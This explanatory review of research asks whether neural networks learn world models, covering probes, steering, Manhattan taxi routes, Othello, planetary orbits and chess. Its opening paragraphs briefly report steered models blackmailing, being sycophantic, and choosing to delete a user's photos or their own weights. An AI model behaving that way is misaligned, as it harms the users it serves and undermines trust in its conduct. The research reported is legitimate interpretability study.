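Sofroniew and colleagues took their emotion directions from stories about characters, but tested their effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own behaviour. According to Barenholtz, they report effects on how often the model blackmails and how sycophantic it is. The directions therefore do more in the model than summarise vocabulary.

It is less clear what these directions represent. Steering with a direction for desperation should make blackmail more likely, but so should steering with one for ruthlessness or dramatic plots. Interpreting a direction as an emotion gives less specific predictions than interpreting it as a birth year, so distinguishing one emotion from similar ones requires testing many different outcomes. The same is true of pain. Barenholtz notes that the models Tagliabue and colleagues steered chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the models' own weights, and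 it isn't obvious that pain would lead to either choice.

These results also concern the model's own behavior, while a probe that reads a *character's* emotion supports a different claim. To test that claim, one would swap the emotion representation at one character's name and check that the model changes what that character does next but not what the others do.

### From Llama-2 to newer models

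Much of this evidence comes from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Recent papers have often used models from 2024, such as Llama-3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The only model in this section released after 2024 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in 2025.

Some of the findings probably apply to newer models too. Karkada and colleagues' argument about word statistics applies to any model that learns from similar text, so newer models should also have directions from which dates and places can be read. It would be surprising if none of those directions affected the model's output.

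The details of these results are unlikely to carry over to newer models. Side effects differed between two sizes of Llama-2, the best layer for steering dates depended on the decade, and the effect of one factuality direction reversed within a conversation. Newer models also often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so an edit to one activation might have no lasting effect because the model can recover the original fact from the text. Researchers have to repeat the intervention on a current model to learn whether it uses a variable.

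The table sums up the evidence for each variable. "Floor" refers to the baselines of Garg and Barenholtz.

| Variable | Decodable above a floor? | Changed by intervention? | Changed as its meaning predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Not measured; year of death beats spelling, but barely beats entity vectors | Yes | Right order, amounts only partly |
| Release year | Yes, above spelling | Yes | Partly, with very large edits |
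| Weekdays, months, letters, ages | Not measured | Yes | Yes, but close to the output |
| Population | Not measured | Mixed | Roughly the right order, absurd amounts |
| Coordinates of places | Yes, though word associations explain much of it | Yes, for longitude and countries | Weakly for longitude; untested for distance and direction |
| Truth | Yes, on new subjects | Yes, in some models | For true/false labels; context can reverse it |
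| Contents of beakers | Not measured | Yes | Yes, after training on that setting |
| Position of a described object | No, the text states it | Yes | Right word for most directions; consequences untested |
| Emotion | Unclear, as the original stories are unavailable | Yes, for the model's behaviour | Loosely; untested for characters |

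## If a model uses a decoded variable, does it have a world model?

A model that uses a decoded variable has a world model in the weak sense that most probing research uses, and it also meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's causal condition. Many people also expect a world model to work for new tasks and its parts to be consistent with each other, but editing one variable in one task tests neither of these.

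For example, a language model might use latitude to say which of two cities is further north, but rely on word associations to say which has longer summer days. Its answers might also contradict each other. Suppose it says that town A is 100 km from town B, B is 100 km from C, and A is 500 km from C. No map can contain all three distances, but each answer could still depend on an internal distance that researchers can read and change.

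### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for this kind of coherence with routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. They trained transformers on text that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", but never a map. They trained one on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random routes. For new pairs of places, between 96% and 99% of the routes the transformers produced were valid. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

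Checking that each next turn is legal is a weak test of whether a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into a board of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart often requires looking many moves ahead.

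They therefore devised two tests that use longer continuations. Both work because the current intersection and the destination fully determine which continuations are valid. In the *compression* test, they take two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. They generate 30 continuations from the first route and check whether the network also accepts every one after the second, meaning it gives each turn a probability above 1%. In the *distinction* test, the two routes lead to different states, so some continuations are valid after only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the network makes.

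| Training routes | Probe's accuracy for the current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could nearly always read the current intersection from the third network's activations, but the network passed the compression test only half the time. Its activations must also contain information about the route to that intersection, and this information affects which turns the network accepts. In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, the location isn't *causally complete*. It could still be causal, since the compression test doesn't measure whether changing the encoded location would change the directions.

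The compression test is very strict, because a single rejected turn counts as failure. If each of the 30 continuations had 50 turns, a network that wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000 at random would pass only about 47% of the time. The third network scored 100% when the continuations were one turn long. The distinction test is hard for the first two networks because even a driver with a perfect map would have low recall if they took only shortest routes, since they would give many valid turns a probability below 1%. That driver should still pass the compression test, which these networks nearly always failed.

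Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that draws the map implied by a network's routes. It starts with the real intersections and adds a false street only when a route makes an impossible turn, choosing the street that keeps the most of the remaining route valid. The third network's map had streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and some that would have to pass over other streets. Occasional mistakes don't seem to explain this. The researchers added mistakes to a set of correct routes so that the same share were faulty as in the network's output, and the program drew a map much closer to the real one. However, the network may make more mistakes per faulty route than the researchers added.

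They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%. With a 10% chance, its share of valid routes fell to 8%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes every time at 10%, and 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were replaced. So it handled detours better than its strange map might suggest.

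### The same tests on Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 and nearly perfect distinction scores, while the one trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00. When each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other network. Vafa suggests in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* that random games help because they include the bad moves that champions avoid.

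A network that imitates people may do so better by treating the same board differently after different openings, since the earlier moves reveal how the players tend to play. But that can't explain why the championship network began making illegal moves so quickly.

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the whole arrangement, but its compression score was 0.21 because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The best score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 110B. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current models from these scores.

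### Testing what a network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned from what a trained network does to what it learns from a little new data. They reason that scientists use a world model to draw conclusions from few observations, so a network that has one should do the same. For Othello, their test works as follows:

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1.
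2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its board.
3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

They then compute two scores. *Respecting state* (R-IB) measures how often the network gives the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state. *Distinguishing state* (D-IB) measures how often it gives different labels to inputs that lead to different states:

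R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here x and x′ are inputs, m(x) is the predicted label, and φ(x) is the true state. If two lists of moves lead to the same board and get the same label in 75 of the 100 runs, that pair has an R-IB of 0.75. Both scores are necessary because a network that labelled every input 1 would have a perfect R-IB but would not distinguish between different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores for Othello so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

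### Orbits without gravity

They used a version of this test for continuous quantities on a transformer trained on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted where planets would go with an R² above 0.9999. But after they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

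They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. A program then searched for a formula that fitted the network's predictions using the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance, r. They did this for five random samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
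| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses and positions to a simple method that predicts each force from the most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The network didn't apply Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five sets of predictions came from one fine-tuned network, so the formulas may differ only because no simple formula fits its predictions.

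The force on a light planet depends on its mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit, so the orbit alone may not be enough to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also ran a version in which the largest force in each orbit was always 1, so that only the distance mattered, and the predictions were still poor.

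Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made mostly poor predictions on a similar task. The prompt listed a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without calling it a force, and asked for its strength at the other times. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have knowledge that they use in some tasks but not in others.

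### Boards grouped by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on Othello, and all of them chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. Training the transformer on Othello left its R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. The fine-tuned networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other four types showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

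This makes sense given the training, which rewards a network for telling boards apart only when their legal moves differ, now or later in the game. It need not conflict with the success of board probes and edits, or with the nearly perfect compression score in the 2024 paper. Those results concern a network doing the task it was trained for, and a network can track the whole board for that task without relying on the whole board when it learns arbitrary labels.

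Another result in the 2025 paper suggests that the networks had learned a lot about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained them to predict whether a board had more black or more white discs. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The earlier training improved performance on all three tasks of this kind, for every type of network. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that networks with better scores on their test tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

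### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it, and proposes three changes.

The first concerns how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and given each value its own random starting vector, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones until training connected them. When Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the coordinates from the finished vectors, its R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance from such a poor map. Using fewer values helps. In a simpler test with waves, they found that

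1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of values and D is the amount of training data. Doubling V therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. One can also avoid the problem by giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

For the second change, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which made ordinary numbers workable by forcing the network to correct for errors. Without the noise, small errors build up as the network predicts one position after another, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. After this change, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than rounded ones at every amount of data the researchers tried.

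The third change limits how many past positions the network can see. Newton's laws need only two, because for a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues trained networks that took different numbers of positions as input, then used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the orbit, such as the lengths of the ellipse's two axes.

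| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network was more accurate at predicting positions further ahead, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So accurate prediction doesn't reveal which model a network has learned, and here the network that predicted better lacked the deeper law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa also compares Kepler and Newton, saying that their models predicted orbits about equally well but Newton's ideas also applied to new tasks.

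Liu and colleagues' evidence for both models comes only from linear probes, and some of the force probe's success is almost guaranteed. Suppose a planet is falling straight towards the sun, with a previous position of 1.00, a current position of 0.98 and a time step of 0.2. A network that correctly predicts the next position as 0.918 makes the acceleration available as a weighted sum of the three positions:

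(0.918 − 2 × 0.98 + 1.00) / 0.04 ≈ −1.05

The true value is −1/0.98², or about −1.04. In these simulations the force equals the acceleration, so a probe could read the force's components from any layer that contains all three positions. This doesn't explain how the probe also recovered the force's overall strength, which isn't a weighted sum of positions. A better test would be to change the force inside the network and check whether the planet's predicted path changes by the right amount. Fine-tuning the network on forces, as Vafa and colleagues did, would show whether it can apply what it has learned.

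One could also object that limiting a network to two positions builds in part of Newton's theory. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses this objection for a system fitted to the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The system assumed elliptical orbits from the start, and estimated how stretched Mars's orbit is at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. A version without that assumption fitted the observations but did not produce an orbit. Freeborn accepts that the assumption makes the success less impressive, but points out that Kepler also considered only a narrow range of curves.

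### Playing chess against the network

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six datasets and four training methods. They then had a program play White against each transformer. The program made only legal moves and tried to get the transformer to reply with an illegal one. In the strongest attack, it looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the transformer gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

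No network was *sound*, which would mean never choosing an illegal move after a legal sequence. The ones trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But the attack succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games to predict the next move. A network trained in the same way on 16 million human games from the website Lichess seemed much more robust, until Balogh and Jelasity started from random openings that were not in its training data:

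| Moves before the attack | Illegal reply when White plays randomly | Illegal reply under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10, from training games | 11% | just under 40% |
| 20, unfamiliar | 24% | 67% |
| 40, unfamiliar | 36% | 79% |
| 60, unfamiliar | 50% | 86% |

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that the network had seemed sound because it kept steering games towards familiar positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The number of moves wouldn't affect a network that only applied the rules to the current board.

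They also tested whether the board decoded by a linear probe affects the network's moves. One attack chose White's moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, but it was sometimes less effective than letting the network choose them. For the networks trained on the three largest datasets, at least 80% of the illegal replies under this attack were also illegal on the probe's board, so the networks made these moves even though the decoded board correctly showed they were illegal. Training networks to represent the board in addition to predicting moves hardly helped.

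Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board the probe reads has no causal role in most of these networks. That may be too strong, because they read the board from the last layer, and earlier layers could already have used it. Editing the board in earlier layers, as researchers did with Othello, would show whether those layers use it.

### How coherent does a world model have to be?

Vafa and colleagues use a strict standard for practical reasons. A network with an incoherent map can give good directions but fail when a road is closed. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a network trained on proteins or orbits also need it to contain more than a collection of shortcuts.

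Li and colleagues use a much weaker standard. They think it reasonable to credit a network with a partial world model if probes do significantly better than chance, even if the probes are far from perfect, because this shows that the network has done more than memorise superficial statistics. But they also write that the crucial question is often whether good performance could extend beyond the current test data, which is much the same concern that Vafa's group has.

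Freeborn avoids a threshold by treating understanding as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system's internal model captures real regularities compactly and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn counts Othello as a success, but argues that neural networks usually have a "fractured" understanding, made of pieces that work locally and don't support each other. Fractured understanding isn't inevitable. Freeborn trained a small transformer on 60% of all sums of two numbers modulo 113. At first it could do only the sums it was trained on. Much later it got nearly all of the others right too, apparently by using one general rule.

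The strict tests are also imperfect, because fine-tuning changes the network, so the result depends on how it learns as well as on what it already contained. In Vafa and colleagues' Othello test, raising the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85, although the starting network was the same. They studied learning because people use these networks as a starting point for new tasks. Their test is therefore good evidence about whether a network will apply a world model to a new task, but weaker evidence about whether it has one.

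Tests of fixed behaviour avoid that problem, but a network can fail them by making one mistake in thousands of steps. It can also fail them while relying on an accurate representation most of the time, as the championship Othello network may do. Failing these tests is therefore strong evidence that a network's behaviour doesn't follow from a single coherent model, but only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variables a probe can read.

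People's mental models would often fail too. Many people can drive a familiar route but get lost after a detour, or fail to recognise a street corner when they approach it from a new direction. The chess networks had to play from a list of moves without seeing a board, and few people could do that for 60 moves without attempting an illegal one. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist catching a ball. The physicist's brain must have some model of how balls move, but it probably doesn't work by applying Newton's laws, and she would probably miss the ball on the moon.

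It would be odd to conclude that the physicist has no model of how balls move. She could also use Newton's laws to calculate where the ball on the moon would land. The laws work on the moon as well as on Earth, and because they are written in symbols, other people can check them and apply them to new problems. So the physicist has a model that would pass Vafa and colleagues' tests, but when someone throws her a ball, she uses a different model that would fail them.
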